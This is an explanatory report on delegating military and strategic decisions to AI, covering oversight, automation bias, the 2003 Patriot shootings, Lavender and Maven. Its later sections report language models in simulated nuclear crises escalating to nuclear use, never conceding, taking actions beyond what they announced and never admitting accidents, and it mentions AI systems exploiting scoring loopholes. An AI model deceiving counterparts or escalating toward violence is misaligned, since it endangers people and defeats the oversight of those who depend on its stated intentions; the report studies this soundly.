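# Delegating Security and Strategic Decisions to AI Systems, and Who Answers for Them

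## What it means to delegate a security decision to an AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to sort intelligence, nominate targets and plan operations, and the companies that build AI use it to write and test their next models. In both settings, someone with authority delegates part of a decision to software. To delegate is to give another party the authority to choose while keeping some power to limit, review or withdraw it. For example, a minister who lets an ambassador settle the wording of a treaty has delegated that choice, but would not have done so by dictating every clause, however much work was left to the ambassador.

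*Minimal Oversight* (2026), a theoretical paper on supervising AI agents, divides a delegation into four parts: a principal who gives the authority, an agent that receives it, a scope (the tasks the agent may perform) and a corrector who reviews and fixes the agent's output. In a headquarters these might be a general, a targeting program, a list of permitted kinds of target and a room of analysts. One of the paper's rules is to judge the agent on its output before correction. A mediocre program looks excellent as long as the analysts catch its errors, and if the general removes them because of that record, the errors will go uncorrected. An AI agent can also pass work to another agent, forming a chain of delegations, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds the condition that no link in the chain may pass on more authority than it received.

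*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. How much supervision a task needs depends partly on how easily people can check the result and whether they can undo it. Security decisions tend to be hard to check and hard to undo. A commander often has to act on a warning before confirming that it is real, and nobody can take back a strike.

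A strategic decision is a choice about war, deterrence, alliances or national power, rather than a single battlefield engagement. Most writing on military AI is about the battlefield, but *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways AI can enter the decision to go to war. A decision-support system, which is software that gives assessments, options or recommendations to a person who formally decides, can shape what leaders believe about a threat. An automated defence can also respond to an attack by itself, and its response can amount to starting a war that no person chose.

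A company may also delegate decisions about how AI develops, asking an AI system to write training code, run experiments and check whether the next model is safe to release. If each generation helps to build a better one, which then does the same, the process is called recursive self-improvement. The engineer overseeing it can end up in the same position as the air-defence officer, signing off on work that has become too fast or too difficult to judge, even though the engineer usually has days to decide and the officer has minutes. Some companies treat this as a danger in its own right. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta's safety policy lists autonomous AI research among the abilities that could weaken the company's understanding and oversight of its systems.

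Many of the newer systems in both settings are built on language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, plans and, when connected to tools, actions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) described agents that fixed reported software faults, shopped online and operated a computer much as a person does. As of late 2026, the strongest models plan and finish long technical jobs with little supervision. AI decision-support systems are also now fully part of current armed conflicts, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) blog post *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), mostly in planning, targeting (as in Gaza) and assessing the effects of attacks. Erskine and Miller list the agreements that brought language models to American defence agencies in late 2024, in which Anthropic worked with the data company Palantir,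 Meta with Scale AI, and OpenAI with the weapons maker Anduril.

### One warning, five ways to delegate

In a hypothetical case, an air-defence command detects twelve fast objects heading for a naval base at four in the morning. If they are missiles, they will land in eight minutes. The commander on duty can wait for confirmation, send the crews to shelter, fire interceptors, or use authority the government granted in advance to strike the launch site on a neighbour's territory, which could start a war. An AI system receives every sensor feed, and the question is how much of the decision it makes.

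Suppose an AI system only summarises, turning a hundred feeds into three lines: twelve tracks, probably cruise missiles, launched from the neighbour's coast. The commander chooses what to do and can stop any action by not ordering it. But the commander knows only what is in the summary. If the software left out that one of two satellites detected no launch, the commander will decide with full authority but incomplete information.

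When the system ranks the options, the screen shows shelter, intercept, wait and strike, in that order, with an estimate of lives lost beside each. The commander still chooses and can refuse all four. But telephoning the neighbour's general staff is not on the list, and at four in the morning the commander could easily consider only the options that are. The commander sees the scores, but probably not how the software weighed sailors' lives against the risk of a wider war.

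If the system recommends a single response, such as firing interceptors and striking the launcher, the commander can only approve or reject it. Rejecting it stops the whole response, but the commander must then put together another plan in whatever time remains, knowing the system's proposal well and the alternatives hardly at all. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* describes a similar control on the Patriot air-defence missile, which can select targets by itself but needs a person to press a "Confirm" button before it engages them.

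Adding a countdown moves the decision from the commander to the software, even if the screen shows the same information as before. The system picks a response and carries it out after sixty seconds unless somebody presses "Abort". The commander can veto the response only within that time, so a commander who is still unsure or on the telephone when it runs out has in effect agreed. Phalanx and C-RAM, guns that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets and shells, can run this way.

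Finally, the system may act alone. It detects a threat, decides to fire and launches, and the commander learns of it afterwards. Nobody on duty can stop the launch. Any human choice came earlier, from the people who wrote the system's rules. They might allow it to fire only interceptors, within thirty kilometres of the base and for the next six hours, and forbid any strike on foreign soil. They know the test results when they write these rules, but not what the radar will show when the system fires.

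Researchers have proposed scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea machines. Feng and colleagues offer a five-level version for today's AI agents, based on the user's role, from operating the agent to merely observing it. They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from ability. Designers can require a very capable agent to ask before every step, or let a simple one run unsupervised all night. So even when a warning system improves, someone still has to decide whether to remove the "Confirm" button.

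### Why the loop labels are too coarse

Officials usually say a human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each action, "on the loop" when a person can watch and stop it, and "out of the loop" when a person does neither. The commander in the warning case is in the loop whether the system summarises, ranks or recommends, so the phrase covers three quite different jobs. Official categories can also blur the distinction between on the loop and out of the loop. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the American definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation. That includes systems with an "Abort" button and systems without one.

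*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, proposes that the Department of Defense stop using the labels altogether, partly because someone has to decide where the loop begins and ends. DiNapoli's example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one in front. The driver is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but only watches if the task is keeping the distance. Similarly, in the naval base example, the commander of a fully automatic system is out of the loop if the task is a single launch, but in the loop if the task includes deciding to switch the system on for the night.

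The labels also don't specify how much the person in the loop must understand. DiNapoli quotes a former C-RAM operator who described the person in that job as someone who "just presses the button that gives the authorization to the weapon". DiNapoli also cites legal scholars who identified nine purposes a human in the loop can serve, including correcting errors, slowing the process down and preserving somebody's job. The label applies equally to a person who catches mistakes and to one who is there only to preserve a job.

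A person can also keep control without approving each action. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within a time, an area and other limits that match the commander's intentions, or else break off or ask the operator. An officer who set those limits carefully may have had more say over the night's events than one who pressed "Confirm" twelve times in forty seconds. Different parts of a decision can also be handled differently. Khachatryan's *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* proposes letting defensive systems act on prior authorization within narrow limits of place and time, while requiring full deliberation for every strategic strike. At the naval base, interceptors would fire automatically, but people would take time to decide what to do about the launch site.

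### Formal authority and actual control

Economists met this problem long before AI did. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model a superior can always overrule a subordinate. She learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. When she is informed, she picks what she likes best. When she is not, and he is, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blind would probably be worse. Her expected result is

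E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the value of her best option, α is the share of that value she gets on average when he chooses, and g(E) is what it costs her to become informed.

The subordinate effectively decides in (1 − E)·e of all cases. If he is informed 95% of the time and his superior 80% of the time, he decides about 19 cases in 100. If hurry and overload mean she is informed only 10% of the time, he decides about 86, even though the organisation's rules haven't changed. Whether that hurts her depends on α. If her best option is worth 100, and we ignore the effort of informing herself, she can expect about 87 in the 10% case when α is 0.9 and about 36 when α is 0.3.

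The model is useful for the warning case because it treats the rubber stamp as rational. When a commander has eight minutes and no independent picture of the situation, approving a recommendation without understanding it can be the best option, and need not be a sign of laziness or credulity. Overload and urgency are two of the conditions that Aghion and Tirole found to shift real authority downwards, and both are normal in an air-defence room during an attack.

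The model does not fit AI systems perfectly. Its subordinate has private aims, such as a career. Software has no career, but α can still fall below 1 because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, designers can give a system an imperfect objective, or the system can exploit loopholes in how they score it. The superior in the model also knows what α is. There have been too few real missile attacks to measure it for a warning system, so the commander cannot tell whether approving blindly is the 87 case or the 36 case.

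### Meaningful human control

The loop labels do not show whether people understand a system well enough to direct it and answer for what it does. Control that meets this standard is usually called "meaningful human control." Richard Moyes of the British disarmament group Article 36 coined the phrase in 2013, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. He applied it to each individual attack and called for adequate information about the context, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for the people involved.

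States have never agreed on a definition of meaningful human control, and the proposals DiNapoli compares differ considerably. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control wants a commander to have full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a means of calling off the attack quickly. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, asks for informed and conscious decisions, proper testing and trained operators, but does not require that anyone be able to intervene once the weapon is in operation. DiNapoli's own definition is looser still, treating control as generally meaningful if a human "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes". On this view, people can exercise control while designing and testing a system, operating it or supervising it, and more effort at one stage can make up for less at another.

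The ICRC doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for having little or none when the weapon selects and attacks its targets. DiNapoli is probably right that it can for interceptors over open water, because the task is narrow, engineers can test it repeatedly, and most mistakes would only waste a missile. The ICRC's doubt looks much stronger for a strike on a neighbour's territory, since there is almost nothing to test against and the designers would have to foresee the political situation at the time. DiNapoli replies to a more general sceptic that a conductor controls an orchestra without playing every instrument. That is true, but a conductor hears a wrong note immediately, while a commander may learn that the alarm was false only after the strike has landed.

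Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they ask in each case who has it and at what level. The commander may control the interceptors while the government loses control of whether the country is at war.

### Answering for the decision

Control matters partly because an identifiable person or body has to answer for the result. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), describes accountability as a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing the warning system's logs would not meet this definition, because nobody would have to defend them. The software cannot be the actor either. The ICRC told the United Nations in 2025 that the humans using a system,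 not the system itself, must comply with the law of war. It can still be hard to find a human who fairly deserves the blame, which philosophers call the responsibility gap.

Oversight is the power and practical ability of others to inspect, correct or stop a decision. Accountability in Bovens's sense comes after a decision, while oversight can also come before it. A parliamentary committee cannot oversee an eight-minute decision while it is happening, but it can inspect the rules the system will follow if it knows the system exists.

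A decision-maker is legitimate if people have good reason to accept its authority, even when they dislike a particular decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this from a descriptive sense, associated with the sociologist Max Weber, in which a regime is legitimate if people believe it is. It also distinguishes legitimate authority from merely effective authority, which people in fact go along with. Crews could follow an automated defence system's orders for years, and the public could raise no objection, because the system had never made a visible mistake or because few people had heard of it. That would not settle whether they had good reason to accept its authority.

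## How human approval can become a formality

A person can sign every strike order and still decide very little. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who has had no chance to inform herself approves proposals blindly, and military reviewers can end up in the same position. They may trust the software too much or have too little time to check it. They see only the information it displays, and often can't tell how it produced its result. Their organisation may also have trained them to agree.

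### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Someone with this bias may act on bad advice, or fail to act because no alarm sounded. The bias gets worse when people repeat the same task many times. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine that often stopped and showed a poorly explained error message until the operator pressed P to proceed. The messages rarely indicated a real problem, so operators got used to restarting the machine dozens or hundreds of times a day. One operator restarted it several times during a real malfunction and unknowingly delivered repeated overdoses.

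In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for the bias in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, a "team member" then suggested an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its suggestion was right.

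Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the chance of switching was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round right also switched less than people who had got none right (18% against more than 25%). These differences are modest, and switching is not always a mistake, since good advice can correct a wrong answer. The pattern across AI backgrounds is therefore better evidence of who follows an AI's advice than of who is misled by it.

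In a follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the original study. In easier rounds where the AI contradicted the person's first answer, civilians followed wrong advice 9% of the time and cadets 3.9%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, so they understate how persuasive bad advice was. In an analysis of wrong advice alone, adjusted for age, skill at the task and other differences, the estimates were about 18% for civilians and 8% for cadets. Both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice, in about 45% of the rounds.

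It's hard to say whether training made the cadets more careful, because they volunteered for the study and took part in 2025, three years after the civilians. A larger problem is that everyone in these experiments gave an answer before seeing the machine's. A targeting analyst usually starts with a target the machine has nominated, so analysts in a headquarters could well defer more often. More accurate software may not reduce these errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of them with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies.

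### Twenty reviewers and ten thousand targets

Even a sceptical reviewer needs time to check a target. Suppose a headquarters has twenty reviewers who each work 480 minutes a day, or 9,600 minutes between them. If the software nominates 1,000 targets a day, the reviewers have 9.6 minutes for each. If it nominates 10,000, they have about 58 seconds. Suppose also that 10% of the nominations are wrong, and that reviewers catch half of the errors when they have 9.6 minutes per target but only a tenth when they have 58 seconds. For simplicity, assume they never reject a correct target.

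| | 1,000 targets | 10,000 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per target | 9.6 | 0.96 |
| Wrong nominations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught | 50 | 100 |
| Wrong approvals | 50 | 900 |
| Wrong share of all approvals | 5.3% | 9.1% |

Ten times as many targets lead to eighteen times as many wrong approvals. With no review, 10% of the approved targets would be wrong. At the fast pace, twenty people work all day to lower that rate by less than one percentage point, though every target still has a human signature. Hiring another 180 reviewers would restore the slower pace, but 500 wrong targets would still get through, because the software would still be wrong a tenth of the time.

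The catch rates here are invented, but twenty reviewers is a realistic number. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting software, helps identify targets using computer vision and other data. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. That is a large gain in speed, but it doesn't show whether the twenty could check each target as well as the two thousand did.

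### What the reviewer cannot see

More time helps only if the reviewer has something to check. A reviewer can reject a target on the list but can't easily notice one that is missing, or learn that a building has become a shelter if the file leaves that out. The experiments above can't measure failures caused by such omissions, because participants could only respond to advice they received.

The reviewer may also be unable to follow the software's reasoning. ARI, an American advocacy group, contrasts older weapons such as Patriot, whose rules engineers could trace line by line, with newer systems that learn their rules from data. A learned system can fail without warning when conditions change. ARI gives the example of an image model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do worse on landscapes in Russia or Germany. Its confidence scores might be just as high there, and the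 boxes it drew around vehicles would look the same to the reviewer.

Kahn and colleagues point to research in which the software's explanations made misplaced trust more likely when they were too simple or too demanding, especially among people who knew little about AI. A reviewer is better off comparing the recommendation with evidence from other sources, though two reports that rest on the same intercepted phone call amount to one piece of evidence.

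### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory counted two of the campaign's eleven Patriot engagements, or 18%, as friendly fire.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew didn't know about, so it didn't answer the battery's signal. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq, and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United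 States, so its crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Commanders then added a safeguard, which failed in a different way. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked with the system for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that batteries began keeping their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired at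 once. With no ballistic missile to intercept, its missile hit a US Navy F-18. A human order had released the weapon, but the officer who gave it didn't know it would do so.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine missiles threatening the areas it defended, and that none of them did damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period. If the software misread one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. A crew that had learned to trust an excellent system would have no reason to expect so many of its alarms to be false.

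The Army had also built this trust into its procedures. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, cites 2002 guidance that made automatic engagement Patriot's default. It also cites critics who said the training favoured rote drills over judgement. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer in the F-18 case for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, because the crews had done what the Army taught them. He writes that officials treated little more than "a warm body" at the controls as enough to meet the requirement for "positive human control".

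The US Navy runs a very similar system, Aegis, with the opposite bias. Several sailors help identify each track, and they learn in training that parts of the equipment may fail. But in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, under great stress, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. According to CSET, Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one. Teaching people to distrust the machine, which would have helped the Tornado crew, could only have made things worse on the *Vincennes*.

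### Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is harder to assess because the main evidence comes from anonymous sources. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account in +972 Magazine based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some said they spent about twenty seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, even though they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases.

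The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The military and the six officers therefore agree that analysts used software to help identify people, but disagree about what it did and how carefully anyone checked. Outsiders cannot settle either point without the system's logs. Six officers' accounts are stronger evidence than one, but the officers may have seen only part of the process, and the military has an obvious interest in having its own account believed.

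Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. A commander who accepts targets at 90% confidence has decided to accept errors, perhaps one in ten if the scores are accurate, before any reviewer opens a file. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important human decision would be the choice of threshold, and giving reviewers more time to apply it would not change that decision.

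### Venezuela and Iran

Most of what the public knows about AI in the American operations of 2026 comes from the press. For Venezuela, ARI cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Pentagon used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, in the raid to seize President Nicolás Maduro. Readers can infer little from that alone about how much of the decision was delegated to the model, which could have summarised documents, compared routes or done something closer to choosing targets.

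Writing about Iran, Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that US Central Command used Maven extensively to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. They consider such systems key to how American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. ARI, also citing press reports, writes that Claude was part of Maven, although Anthropic and the Pentagon were then in dispute over limits on Claude's use. Neither account describes Maven as ordering strikes by itself. American policy calls for human judgement over the use of force, and ARI describes Maven as software that finds targets while people decide what to do about them.

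ARI also says there were documented targeting errors. In March 2026 a group of senators wrote to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, demanding answers about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties. But a strike on a school doesn't show that AI nominated it as a target, since outdated maps and human mistakes have long caused such strikes. ARI concludes that it's unclear whether analysts could properly assess the system's recommendations. To find out, an investigator would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they spent on each and how many they rejected.

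### Machine advice on going to war

Leaders deciding whether to start a war usually have more time than a Patriot crew, but they could defer to a machine too. Erskine and Miller worry that people mistake fluent language models for careful judges. A president who believes that a system has weighed the evidence, and perhaps the ethics, may find it easier to follow its advice and blame it for the consequences. They argue that this would let leaders "off the moral hook" and weaken a restraint that comes from having to take responsibility for the decision. They rely partly on the claim that such models cannot really reason. That claim is increasingly hard to maintain, but the worry doesn't depend on it, because a leader can just as easily shift responsibility to a system that reasons well.

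Erskine and Miller acknowledge that direct machine advice on starting wars is still mostly hypothetical. But they cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with US special forces have already tested systems that forecast attacks.

The case for such systems is that human leaders often make these decisions very badly. They get frightened and tired, listen to advisers who agree with them, and see hostile plans in ambiguous events. Software can process far more reports than any staff and doesn't panic. On the *Vincennes*, the computer was right, and a crew that had deferred to it would have let the airliner pass.

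That example only partly supports the optimists. Aegis measured whether an aircraft was climbing, which engineers can test thousands of times. Forecasting a war requires estimating what another government intends, and there are few past cases to test those estimates on. Suppose that in 1,000 crises the adversary really plans to attack in ten. A system that detects nine of those and raises a false alarm in only 5% of the others would issue about 59 warnings, about 50 of them false. A leader who struck first on every warning would start about 50 wars that the other side had not planned. Striking first would also prevent anyone from learning whether the attack was coming.

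Machine advice therefore looks safer as a reason to wait than as a reason to strike. If the generals report an attack and the software doesn't detect one, the disagreement is a good reason to look again. But leaders would have to consult the software consistently. A leader who wants a war could cite only the forecasts that support it, and would become more confident without judging the situation any better.

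### Green's objection, and what might help

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that even a sincere requirement for human review can do harm. He examined 41 policies on human oversight, mostly concerning civilian government, and argues that the evidence suggests people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argues that the promise of review makes faulty systems seem acceptable, so agencies adopt software they would otherwise have had to fix or reject. Having a reviewer also provides someone to blame when something goes wrong, as the F-18 reprimand suggests.

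If the software would have been in use anyway, imperfect review is better than none. In the invented headquarters, the slow reviewers prevent fifty wrong strikes. But if the government approved a system with a 10% error rate only because someone promised human review, the other fifty wrong strikes are partly the result of that promise. Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency must justify using the algorithm, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and then win public approval before adopting it. Armed forces could provide evidence that their oversight works even where secrecy rules out public approval.

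Training probably helps somewhat. The cadets followed bad advice less often than the civilians, although they rejected good advice just as often. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews to question the system's classifications and had them practise cases like the friendly-fire incidents. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training had not become much longer, that soldiers still left the job before becoming truly proficient, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not go as planned.

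The case for slower review is stronger, but the amount of time matters. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon engages, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defences. Five seconds might stop an accidental launch, but it is too short to investigate a target. Even the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about sixty seconds. Delay can also leave too little time to stop an incoming missile. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire without its approval, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that to work. He still favours a high level of automation against a mass missile attack.

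Independent evidence would have helped more in the Tornado case. The British inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. For targets chosen over hours or days, reviewers could record their own judgement from separate sources before seeing the software's, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did. The extra time this takes is partly intended, and it would limit how many targets a headquarters could approve in a day.

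Headquarters could also measure how often reviewers overrule the software, but that number is easy to misread. In the invented example, reviewers reject 5% of targets at the slow pace and 1% at the fast one. An official who saw only those figures might conclude that the software had improved. A better test is to plant cases whose answers are already known. Out of 100 planted errors, reviewers would catch about 50 at the slow pace and about 10 at the fast one, and a commander could cut the number of targets until the catch rate recovered. This could work for target lists, where analysts can reuse old cases, but a government deciding whether to believe a forecast of war has hardly any to plant.

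## What language models do in simulated nuclear and military crises

Real nuclear crises are too rare to test an AI adviser on, so researchers simulate them. They give a language model a country to lead or advise, a rival and a list of possible actions, and record what it chooses. The results show how a model's choices change with the rules, the country and even the language of the question. It is much harder to use the results to calculate a single figure for how dangerous a model would be in a real headquarters.

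The first of these experiments date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), five models acted for countries in simulated wargames. All five escalated, meaning they moved to more dangerous levels of threat or force, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a game about a US-China conflict, with no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026).

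### Payne's crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a longer contest between three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, one with more and better nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

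On each turn, both models assessed the situation and the other side's honesty, then forecast its next move. Each then publicly announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither model saw the other's choice before making its own. The models had 30 actions to choose from, ranging from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and nuclear threats to an all-out attack on the enemy's cities. Payne scored the actions from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for the all-out attack, but showed the models only the descriptions.

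The simulation then compared the two actions. The side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident, which moved the action one to three steps up the list. Only the side that had the accident knew that the extra escalation was unintended.

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, which in this game meant strikes on military targets. In 16 (76%), at least one side reached the level of strategic threats, such as targeting major cities and demanding surrender. Strategic attacks happened three times, and a model chose only one of them.

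| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games at the tactical level or above | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Games at the strategic-threat level or above | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic attacks | 0 | 1, by choice | 2, both by accident |
| Wins against rivals, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against rivals, with deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of its two cases and a round of tactical strikes in the other. It described those strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned them into an attack on cities. A person who had approved the plan because of its limits would have approved a different attack from the one that occurred.

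The 95% figure covers every action from 450 upwards on Payne's scale, including two options that are only threats. An appendix reports three strategic threats that came before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so some of the 20 games may have involved no nuclear explosion.

In about 650 decisions, no model made a concession, though eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, starting with a purely symbolic gesture. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times. Nuclear threats rarely made the other side back down. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn, and the opponent de-escalated after only a quarter of them.

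The models also misled each other. Claude's low-level actions matched what it had announced 84% of the time, but at the middle levels, where nuclear threats begin, 70% of its actions went further than it had announced. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. Although the prompts raised the possibility of admitting to an accident, no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

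### What the rules rewarded

Payne calls the absence of concessions "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming". The game's rules, given in the appendices, partly explain it. Because territory went to whichever side escalated further, a concession lost territory whenever the opponent did anything stronger. A game could end in conquest, surrender, mutual destruction or at a turn limit, but not in a negotiated settlement. Mutual destruction required both sides to launch an all-out attack on the same turn, and a side that launched alone gained territory. Strategic threats carried no more weight than an ordinary nuclear threat until one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon, so a leader who wanted a strategic threat to carry more weight had a reason to use a tactical weapon first. The models never saw the scoring formula, but they saw the results of every earlier turn and could infer which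 moves worked.

The instructions also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, backing down would cause allies to defect. In another, the side that hesitated "faces total annihilation" and success required "decisive nuclear action". The instructions described one of the two leaders as an unpredictable politician with a high tolerance for risk. When Claude played that leader and wrote that its reputation for unpredictability would keep the enemy guessing, it was at least partly repeating its instructions.

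Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in both roles, which is a good answer to the worry about personalities. Restraint was also clearly possible under these rules. In the first-strike scenario, Claude opened one game by standing its forces down because the intelligence about an imminent attack had "significant gaps". In the alliance scenario, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond the mildest nuclear signal, while Claude's game against itself went nuclear by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. The differences between the models are therefore probably real, but these games can't show how often any of them would use nuclear weapons under rules that rewarded a settlement.

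### Why deadlines reversed the ranking

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn maximum. The other twelve ended on a fixed turn between the 12th and the 20th, and the side holding more territory at that point won. Claude won every open-ended game against a rival model but only a third of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline. The most escalatory action it took in an open-ended game was typically moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, its peak was typically somewhere between threatening cities and issuing a final warning. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", chose a limited nuclear strike, and won.

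Payne thinks GPT-5.2 behaved this way because safety training gave it a high threshold for escalation rather than an outright ban. In this kind of training, human raters reward the answers they prefer, and they may tend to prefer diplomatic ones. Payne acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this explanation.

The end of the game could explain much of it without any theory about training. The opponent can't retaliate after the last turn, so a strike that would be reckless on turn 5 may carry no penalty on turn 15. The model could also reason for as long on the final turn as on the first. Real deadlines differ in both respects. The commander at the naval base has only eight minutes to decide, and the neighbour could still retaliate afterwards.

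The deadlines also appeared only in the games about regime survival and an expected first strike, not in those about alliances and rising powers, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the scenario. Payne mentions early rounds without an enforced deadline in which GPT-5.2 held back even when its briefing said that survival depended on striking first, which is some evidence that the deadline itself matters. But the samples are small, and GPT-5.2's 0% comes from four games. The safest conclusion for anyone testing such a system is that a model's restraint in an open-ended exercise does not show how it will act when one side is about to lose for good.

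### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues asked many short questions instead of playing a few long games. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and at Scale AI, which worked with Meta to bring language models to American defence agencies. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, with 76 on escalation and 25 each on arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to start one. The researchers then varied the country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 responses.

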